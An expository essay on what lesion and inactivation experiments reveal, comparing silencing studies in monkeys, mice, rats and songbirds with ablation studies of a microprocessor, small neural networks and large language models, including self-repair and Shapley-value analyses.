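The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is one of the best-known examples of a brain region whose activity follows a decision. When a monkey watches moving dots and reports their overall direction by looking at one of two targets, many LIP neurons fire increasingly strongly as evidence for one target builds up. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion.

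They first measured choice probability, which describes how well one neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions. Silencing LIP, whose activity better predicted the monkeys' choices, reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

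The drug did affect behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. Silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues also checked whether other areas were compensating in the motion task. Performance did not change within or across sessions, as it might have if other areas were gradually taking over. In six further sessions they put both targets on the same side, so that the unsilenced LIP in the other hemisphere would be of little help, and again found no clear impairment. They still left open the possibility that other areas work in parallel with LIP and make it unnecessary in the motion task.

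Six years later, in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found that all four of their monkeys initially chose the side opposite the silenced tissue less often. The effect might have been easy to miss, but they had mapped the extent of the relevant neurons in each monkey, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, and analyzed the first hundred trials separately. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by the five hundredth, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

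Averaging over a session can hide an effect like this. If a bias declines steadily to zero over 500 trials, its average over 1,000 trials is a quarter of its starting size. The compensation was also specific to the task. Two of the monkeys, tested at the end of the experiment, still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity", so a null result doesn't rule out a causal role.

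This does not fully explain the earlier result, since Katz and colleagues looked for changes within sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections spared enough of LIP to allow faster compensation, and that the earlier motion display was so conspicuous that monkeys had less need to accumulate evidence. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. The two studies' results also differ less than their main claims imply. Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found a bias towards one side, and the effects on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey. Neither study shows that monkeys need LIP to judge motion accurately.

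### Silencing both sides

The clearest example of backup comes from the two hemispheres of the mouse brain. While a mouse plans a movement, neurons in its premotor cortex maintain activity that indicates which movement is coming. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced much of this area in one hemisphere and then let it recover. The activity for the planned movement quickly returned. When they did the same in both hemispheres, the activity did not return and the mice lost the plan.

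To test whether the two hemispheres were halves of a single circuit, Li and colleagues cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects them. They found that each hemisphere could still maintain the activity, and so hold the plan, by itself. Normally, each can also restore the plan in the other. The experiment is the two-sided test that Auburtin demanded. The result is also relevant to the mice with the steering wheel, because Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced the motor cortex on only one side at a time.

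After researchers suppressed the secondary motor cortex on one side of the mouse brain, neurons on the other side began to represent eye movements in the direction that the suppressed side normally handled, according to *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*. That activity was important for recovery.

Backup can also exist within a hemisphere. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, mice could still discriminate between stimuli when either of two forelimb areas was silenced during a delay, but silencing both generally had stronger effects. The combined effect was stronger even at lower laser power, which makes it less likely that the difference came only from silencing more tissue.

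Even structures in very different parts of the brain can compensate for damage to each other. Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes a monkey's eyes jump. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, reports that permanent damage to one of them disrupts these movements only temporarily, while damage to both causes lasting problems. Researchers can also disable a second area after an animal has recovered from damage to the first. Some animals partly regain their grasp after a stroke in the primary motor cortex, but can lose it again when researchers temporarily silence premotor areas. This suggests that the recovered ability depends on the premotor areas, though the original ability may have depended on them less.

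### Skills that survive a lesion but not silencing

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found cases where temporary silencing seems to give a less accurate picture of a brain region's function than permanent damage, even though it gives the brain less opportunity to adapt. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Injecting a small amount of muscimol into the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill, but permanently destroying a much larger part of the motor cortex did not.

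Bence Ölveczky's team discovered the discrepancy by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. An injection had damaged one rat's motor cortex, so Ölveczky decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly, with the same movements as before. It had not practised in the meantime, so it could not have relearned the skill with another part of its brain.

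Otchy and colleagues argue that suddenly silencing the motor cortex disrupted other circuits that produced the movements. Nobody had identified those circuits in rats, so the team turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are well mapped. In these birds, a region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is essential for song. Birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Birds with Nif temporarily silenced typically sang within twenty minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds.

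To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and many of the first songs were badly degraded. Both recovered, and the song was normal by the second day. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif. In a computer model of HVC as a chain of neurons, removing the input from Nif left many neurons below the threshold for firing, so activity often stopped before the end of the song. Letting each neuron gradually adjust its own threshold restored the whole sequence without practice. Other mechanisms could explain the recovery, but the recordings show that silencing Nif impaired song at least partly by disturbing HVC.

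Otchy and colleagues distinguish between permissive and instructive brain regions. A permissive region must be active for a behaviour to occur but supplies none of the information behind it. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Suddenly silencing either kind can cause a deficit. The effects in the steering-wheel task are easier to interpret as evidence of an instructive role, because their size followed the amount of visual information at each site and their timing followed the arrival of that information. There is no obvious reason why a general disturbance would produce this pattern.

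Permanent lesions have the opposite weakness, since an animal that recovers may never have needed the region or may have found a substitute. Otchy and colleagues largely excluded relearning by preventing practice, but few experiments do this. Rats do, however, need the motor cortex to learn the lever task in the first place. In Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky explains that the belief that the motor cortex stores learned skills came largely from studies of fine, dexterous movements, which lesions often severely impair.

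Whether an animal needs a brain region for a behaviour can depend on what else the animal has learned. Mizes, Escola and Ölveczky (2024) found that rats could still perform automatic movement sequences after motor cortex lesions if they had learned the sequences in isolation. Lesions impaired the same sequences if the rats had also practised following cues in a task that required the motor cortex.

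### Effects on neurons outside the target

Silencing one brain region can change others, such as HVC, and can also disturb neurons just outside the target. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) used light to suppress excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. Near the light, firing fell by only about a quarter, so most of the target's activity remained. About 0.3 millimetres away, they also recorded 214 single neurons and small clusters whose responses to visual patterns changed when the light was on.

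| Change in response, about 0.3 mm from the light | Share of affected units |
|---|---|
| Weaker at all contrasts | 42.5% |
| Stronger at low contrast, weaker at high | 28.5% |
| Weaker at low contrast, stronger at high | 20.1% |
| Stronger at all contrasts | 8.9% |

Stray light can't easily explain these changes. Suppression took about 93 milliseconds to appear at the more distant sites, compared with 31 milliseconds near the light, and firing at the distant sites did not change when the screen was blank. The disturbance must have travelled through connections between neurons.

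Silencing some neurons can also bring others into use. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. Researchers marked the 6% of neurons in one part of the hippocampus that had been active in that place. When they inhibited the marked neurons, a previously quiet group became active and formed an alternative map of the place. The researchers used this second map to abolish the preference. In another experiment, a lesion could appear to have no effect because a second map replaced the one it removed.

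A larger injection or a stronger light is more likely to silence the whole target, but also more likely to silence neighbouring tissue. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that spillover exaggerates a region's importance, while a spared portion of the target may be enough to support the behaviour. In the visual cortex experiment, the monkeys' ability to detect faint patterns fell consistently only when activity declined both at the target and nearby. When some of the neighbouring neurons became more active instead, the effects on behaviour varied, and the researchers could not have told why without the second set of recordings.

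## Lesion tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can check the conclusions of a lesion study on a machine, because its designers know what each part does. They have no such check for the brain, where an area may take part in a task even though silencing it has no effect. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who gathers a hundred computers damaged by a hammer and picks out the few that have trouble only with their video output. The damage in these computers overlaps at the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but still has no idea how a computer produces a picture.

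The story favors lesioning because a video card has a single function. Lesioning did worse in a real test on a part that runs every program.

### Three games on one microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run commercial games, and it showed the state of every transistor without noise.

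Jonas and Kording used the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game, and checked whether the processor drew the first frame.

| Games stopped by the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

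The 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect may still be in use. The test ended at the first frame, so it would miss a transistor that matters only later in the game. Forcing a transistor on also differs from removing it. Forcing it on changes nothing if the transistor would have been on at the critical moments anyway, and can send a false signal to the rest of the chip if it should have been off.

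### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The processor reads a game's instructions from memory one at a time and carries out simple operations, such as adding two numbers or moving a number from one register (a small internal store) to another. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that the 186 transistors whose lesions each stopped only one game perform generic operations that one program happens to use and another does not. Broca's reasoning would instead locate each game in the transistors whose lesions stopped it, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". A transistor whose lesion stops only *Donkey Kong* and one whose lesion stops only *Space Invaders* would even form a double dissociation.

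Suppose that lesioning one transistor disrupts the carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth when the chip adds two numbers. Only games that need this carry before their first frame will fail to start. The transistor is then part of the circuit that carries a one to the fifth digit, and researchers can use this description to predict which untested programs will fail. If they called it a "Donkey Kong transistor" instead, they would wrongly predict that no untested program would fail.

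Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A lesion can show that a behaviour depends on a part. To find the part's role, researchers have to propose a specific operation that it performs and test the predictions that follow, including what should stay unaffected.

The number of game-specific transistors also depends on how many games the researchers test. Each of the 200 transistors whose removal stopped two games would have looked specific to one if the study had left out the other. A study with only two of the three games would have found an average of 257 game-specific transistors across the three possible pairs, instead of 186. Adding a fourth game would probably rule out some of the 186, but it could also add transistors whose removal had stopped none of the first three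 games.

Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation, so that a lesion could disrupt only that operation. Testing Lashley's rats in a dark maze without odours would similarly limit the senses they could use. Isolating one function is much easier in a chip than in an animal, since hardly any behaviour uses only one brain function.

### How far the chip resembles a brain

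One objection is that a processor is very different from a brain. A small team designed the processor over a few years, it has one type of transistor, and it behaves the same way every time. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, and typically have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains also have much more redundancy and can reorganize after damage. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution about generalizing from the processor.

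They answer that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has fewer parts and no noise, and researchers can record from or damage any part of it. If a method fails under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it more on a brain. They also note that brains, like processors, contain modules that can switch their inputs and outputs.

This answer is convincing for lesions that have no effect, because they should be more common in a brain with more backup. It is weaker for apparent specialization. The chip can run any program, so no part of it is dedicated to one game, whereas Jonas and Kording themselves say that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialization than the processor. The study shows that a selective deficit can be misleading, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in brains.

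### Transformers with a known circuit

Lesioning identifies the correct circuit in some artificial networks. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used an automated search based on ablation to look for two such circuits, one with 10 connections that calculates the proportion of x's in the input and one with 15 that reverses a list. With zero ablation, the search recovered both perfectly. These cases are favourable because a compiler is unlikely to include a backup for the part being lesioned.

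Even when a system's workings are known, the right answer can depend on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes compiled models with two different "ground truth" circuits, one for zero ablation and one for resample ablation. The search methods recovered a circuit perfectly when they used the ablation that defined it. The two circuits can differ, for example, when a connection carries the same value on every input. Setting that value to zero may break the model, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing.

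Compiled weights also look unlike those of ordinary trained models. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore offers transformers trained to follow a known circuit, with more realistic weights and activations. Such models are hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) began with 30 candidate programs and ended with eight usable models, because 21 trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile.

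In language models, patching a component sometimes has a large effect even though ablating it has almost none. One explanation is self-repair, in which later parts of the model change their output to offset the damage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) presents constructed networks that behave this way without any repair mechanism. In these networks, patching any one of the components that carry the decision reverses it, but ablating any one of them does not.

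Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score on a first input and −3 on a second, and the network answers "yes" if the total is positive. On the first input the total is 2. Removing one component leaves 1, so the answer is still "yes". Replacing that component's contribution with its value from the second input gives $1 - 3 = -2$, so the answer becomes "no".

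### A game player with nineteen neurons

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) went beyond single lesions, using a network small enough for them to work out afterwards why each lesion had its effect. The network played *Space Invaders* with 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons received a compressed version of two game frames, and six output neurons each represented an action. An evolutionary algorithm had selected the wiring and the weights. The network was a mediocre player, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human.

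They first removed every neuron and every connection singly, with 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. They then removed combinations to estimate each part's Shapley value. Both methods found that most parts contributed little, and both ranked the same connection first. They disagreed about several of the others. (The numbers are labels, and input neurons have negative ones.)

| Part | Removed alone | Shapley value |
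|---|---|---|
| Neurons −1 and −9 | Largest losses among neurons | Below neuron 0 |
| Neuron 0, the action "do nothing" | Little effect | Highest among neurons |
| Neuron −4 | Little effect | Negative |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | Largest loss of all | Highest among connections |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Little effect | Strongly negative |

Removing neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, yet removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did almost none. Fakhar and Hilgetag traced this difference to two opposing inputs to neuron 0, excitation from neuron −4 and inhibition from the self-connection. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player stands still. If the connection from neuron −4 is also removed, nothing drives neuron 0 and the player moves normally again. The second lesion therefore repairs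 the damage from the first, as in the Sprague effect.

The same conflict explains the signs of the two connections' Shapley values. Let $v$ be 1 if the player moves and 0 if it stands still. It stands still only when the input from −4 is present and the loop is missing, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{loop}} &= \tfrac12\big[v(\text{loop}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{input})\big] = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1) = 0.5\\
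\phi_{\text{input}} &= \tfrac12\big[v(\text{input}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{loop})\big] = \tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(0) = -0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

A single lesion would reveal the loop but not the input that makes the loop necessary.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased ranking and that Shapley values are more accurate. This is a bit too strong, because the two methods measure different things. A single lesion correctly shows that the intact network can do without neuron 0. The Shapley value averages over networks with many other parts missing. The connection from −4 has a negative Shapley value, but cutting it would not improve the intact player.

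The conflict also doesn't fully explain why neuron 0 has the highest value of any neuron. Every lesion of neuron 0 removes its loop and its input together, which should be harmless according to this explanation.

The single lesions that reduced the score most also tended to cause the largest changes in the correlations between neurons' activity, but these changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. The agreement between the two effects of lesioning could therefore mislead by making the single-lesion ranking seem more credible.

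Testing every combination of neurons would have required 524,288 versions of the network, and testing every combination of connections would have required about $2.3 \times 10^{15}$. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 orders of adding the parts, which gave about 70,000 different combinations. At 16 games each, that is more than 1.1 million games for a network of 19 neurons.

### What later units do with a signal

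Lesion studies often begin with parts whose activity follows the task. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of the five they illustrate is directly involved in brightness. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) asked more generally how well a unit's activity indicates what it contributes to the output.

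They first gave a single artificial neuron 30 waves as inputs and calculated each input's Shapley value at every moment. When the neuron simply added the waves, each contribution was identical to the input. When it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. But when it passed the sum through tanh, a function that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1, the contributions became distorted in ways that depended on the other inputs.

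Two inputs are enough to see why. In this example, input A has the same activity both times, and only its partner B changes.

| A | B | Output, tanh(A + B) | Loss from removing A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.031 | 0.396 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

With B at 2, the output is already close to its maximum, so removing A barely matters. With B at −1, removing A changes the output from 0 to −0.762. Someone who recorded only A would see no difference between the two cases.

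Fakhar and colleagues then studied a network of 36 interconnected units that predicted a chaotic series of numbers. A final layer, the readout, multiplied each unit's activity by a weight and added the results. Unit 32 was nearly silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed substantially to the output. Units with large readout weights could contribute a lot with little activity, while those with small weights could contribute little even when their activity fluctuated widely. The correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

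Part of this is unsurprising given the readout weights, since an activity of 0.007 with a weight of 100 adds as much to the output as an activity of 0.7 with a weight of 1. More importantly, Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after each lesion to keep the network stable. The contributions they calculated therefore reflect what the network lost after partly adjusting, as in an animal that has had time to recover, and not only what the unit did in the original network.

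A unit can also be very active and contribute almost nothing because its effects cancel. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) examined a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One neuron in its first layer was highly active on images of a 3 but hardly affected the network's score for "3". The researchers split the neuron's influence into 16,384 paths through the later layers and found strong positive and negative paths that almost cancelled.

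Their simplest example has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the output

$$d = a + b - ab .$$

When inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input is removed, so $a$ and $b$ are a backup pair. But $a$ reaches the output by two paths, one direct and one through a unit that computes the product $ab$. Cutting only the direct path lowers the output to 0, and cutting only the path through the product unit raises it to 2. Removing $a$ cuts both paths, and the effects cancel. Lesioning a whole unit can therefore have no effect even when cutting any one of its paths would change the output.

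### From digit classifiers to a language model

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley analysis to larger networks. They first trained digit classifiers with 200 intermediate neurons, with and without a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 did no harm. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at about 50%. The same task can therefore be concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many, depending on how the network was trained.

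The language model was Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers, each with eight blocks called "experts". In each layer, a router picks two experts to process each token. Dixit and colleagues estimated how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in an early layer stood out on all these tasks. Removing it cut average accuracy, which had been 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in the same layer made no significant difference.

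They then ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and removed them while the model solved school maths problems, on which it normally scored about 65%.

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least important expert | Slight increase |
| 5 least important | Fell by 4% |
| 70 least important | Fell by 14% |
| One highly important expert | Similar to removing the 70 least important |
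| 40 most important | Fell to zero |

Arithmetic in this model is clearly not spread evenly over all the experts. But an expert that every task needs may not be specialized for arithmetic, much like the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game. Dixit and colleagues found more specialization in later layers, where the same experts tended to matter for related tasks but not unrelated ones.

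In a third network, which generates pictures of faces, the choice of measure could hide a lesion's effect. When Dixit and colleagues removed a group of filters that contributed to teeth, the network produced people smiling with closed lips. The faces still looked realistic, so a test that scored only realism might have found no effect. Removing the filters for both eyes and teeth left a strange dark shape around the eyes.

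### The cost of combinations

Testing lesions in combination takes far more runs than testing them one at a time. Testing every transistor on three games takes 10,530 runs, while testing every pair would take about 18.5 million. For Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the $256!$ possible orders. The sampling took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor, even after they had reduced the precision of the model's weights to speed it up.

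Averaging over random orders gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the Shapley value. If a part's effect varies from one order to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error after $m$ orders is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If Mixtral's experts share an accuracy of 87.8%, the average expert contributes about 0.34 percentage points. If the standard deviation were typically 5 points, 1,000 orders would give a standard error of 0.16 points, almost half the average contribution. This would be precise enough to identify the one outstanding expert but not to rank the many minor ones. Halving the error would take four times as many orders, or about five weeks.

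Fakhar and Hilgetag faced the same trade-off when they looked for interactions between pairs of connections. They used 100 orders instead of 1,000, which makes the standard error about three times as large, and kept only the most extreme interactions to limit false positives. They acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary and affected how many paradoxical effects they found.

Random orders also include many networks with most of their parts missing. Removing the 40 most important experts reduced Mixtral's accuracy on maths problems to zero, and a model with a random half of its experts would lack 20 of those 40 on average. Many of the sampled models may therefore be too damaged to do the task. If so, adding one more expert shows little about what that expert does in a working model.

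Considering only pairs takes less computation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation to estimate Shapley values for all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 maths problems. The most important heads were mainly in layers 8 to 16 of 22. But a pairwise analysis can miss larger groups of heads that back each other up. If any one of three heads is enough for a task, removing one or two of them from the intact model has no effect, and only removing all three shows that the task depends on them.

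## Damaging heads, layers and weights of language models

In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues removed single units from image classifiers and found that a unit's preference for one class of image poorly predicted how much accuracy fell without it. Networks that had memorized their training data also depended more on single units than networks that generalized well. Researchers have since damaged larger parts of language models, including attention heads and whole layers. Later parts of the model can compensate for the damage and hide it, an effect called self-repair. Unlike an animal's recovery from a lesion, self-repair happens immediately and involves no learning.

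### Direct and total effects

Self-repair shows up as a gap between two measures of a component's importance. When a transformer has finished processing a token, its residual stream $r$ is the sum of all the component outputs $c_i$. The model divides $r$ by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's overall size, and compares the result with a fixed direction $w_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. Leaving out constant terms, the token's logit is

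$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{S} = \sum_i \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{S}.$$

Each term in the sum is one component's direct effect, the amount it adds to the logit without acting through later components. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond. Ablation also removes input that later components may depend on, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect.

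In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

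Ablating attention layer 18, for example, increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers, which normally reduced the logit of the model's preferred answer, also reduced it less.

Only the change in layer 20 resembles a backup. The change in the MLP layers could occur without one. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and a later MLP subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Removing the head then lowers the logit by only 1, even though the head's direct effect is 2, because the MLP no longer subtracts 1. Half the damage seems to have been repaired, but the model has no other component that could do what the head did.

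In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some of the models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Self-repair occurred in many later heads, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, so ablation still caused a small average loss, and it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the ablated head's original direct effect, and the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of the damage was repaired.

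### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair involves no change in the output of any later head or MLP. Suppose researchers ablate a head that has no other component after it. The residual stream usually shrinks, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and the scale falls from $S$ to a smaller value $S'$. If $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the old scale, the new logit is $\frac{S}{S'}(\text{logit} + \Delta DE)$, and so

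$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE .$$

When removing a component makes layer normalization divide by a smaller number, everything the other components contributed is amplified, which repairs some of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

A small change in scale can have a large effect on the logit. Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, its closest rival has 10, and the head adds 0.5 to the right token and nothing to the rival. If the scale ratio after ablation is 1.02, the right token's logit becomes $1.02 \times 11.5 = 11.73$. It falls by only 0.27, because rescaling offsets almost half of the 0.5 lost with the head. But the rival's logit rises to 10.2, so the right token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, a loss of 0.47. The odds between the two tokens depend only on this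 lead, and rescaling restores very little of it.

The type of ablation also affects rescaling. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation and every time under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer of the same model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. A weak or reversed effect may therefore depend on what value the researcher substitutes for the head's output.

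### Units selected for language

Removing several parts at once leaves less of the model to compensate. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) chose which parts to remove with a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the residual stream units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings. In a model like Llama 3 8B, which has 131,072 such units, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

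Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after the top 1% of units were removed. It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after the same number of random units were removed. Across ten models and three language benchmarks, removing even the top 0.125% caused a large drop in performance, while removing as many random units had very little effect. The same approach found specialized units for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for social inference in only four.

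*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the selected units may be outliers, and that setting them to zero can create activations unlike any the model normally produces, damaging it for reasons unrelated to language. The random units matched the selected ones only in number, but a matched control would also need units with similar activation strength and frequency.

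### The strongest evidence for localization

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison, between groups of neurons that each matter for a different kind of task. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Each question came in two versions with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

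They scored every MLP neuron by a method called attribution patching. If $a_i$ is a neuron's activation on the original question and $a_i'$ its activation on the other version, its score is

$$(a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\big(\text{logit}_{\text{original answer}} - \text{logit}_{\text{other answer}}\big).$$

Han and colleagues estimated how far replacing each neuron's activation with its activation from another version of the question would shift the model's preference between the two answers. For each task, they then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons in this way and tested the model on all the other tasks.

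| Neurons important for | Accuracy loss on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing the neurons associated with one kind of task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks of that kind and 2.5% on others. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the difference. Removing language neurons introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

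In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated only language from everything else. This suggests that the groups do not reflect vocabulary, even though social tasks mention feelings and physical tasks mention materials.

This is strong evidence of specialization, but it doesn't show that the top 0.1% contains everything that supports an ability. The models kept most of their accuracy on social reasoning after the ablation. Attribution patching can also miss backups. In the earlier example where two inputs combine as $d = a + b - ab$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is zero when both inputs are 1. Each input would get a score of zero, even though the output depends on having at least one of them. The groups that Han and colleagues found could have undetected backups, which might not be specialized in the same way.

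### Weights shared by three languages

Other researchers have looked for specialization by removing individual weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) further trained six models on English, Chinese and French and multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate its importance. They found a core of weights that mattered for all three languages and others that mattered mainly for one.

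The researchers measured the lesions' effects by how well the models' activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the top 1% of core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. They also removed random weights as a control, and the comparison makes it unlikely that removing just any weights would have the same effect.

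The random control doesn't distinguish losing something the model shares with the brain from losing nearly all language ability. The core lesion raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That is much worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 150,000. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing lesions that damage overall performance equally.

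Removing the weights that mattered mainly for one language gives better evidence of specialization, because the models remained broadly functional. In Mistral-8B, each lesion weakened predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of the matching language. Lesioning English weights also affected predictions for French more than for Chinese, and lesioning French weights affected predictions for English more than for Chinese. This suggests partial specialization within a largely shared system.

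### Masking heads in a model of cells

A failed lesion can be hard to interpret even when the random control has an effect, as happened with Geneformer. This transformer was trained on 30 million cells, each represented by its genes in order of activity. Some researchers had treated strong attention from one gene to another as evidence that the first regulates the second. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory links, then set the output of the best ones to zero.

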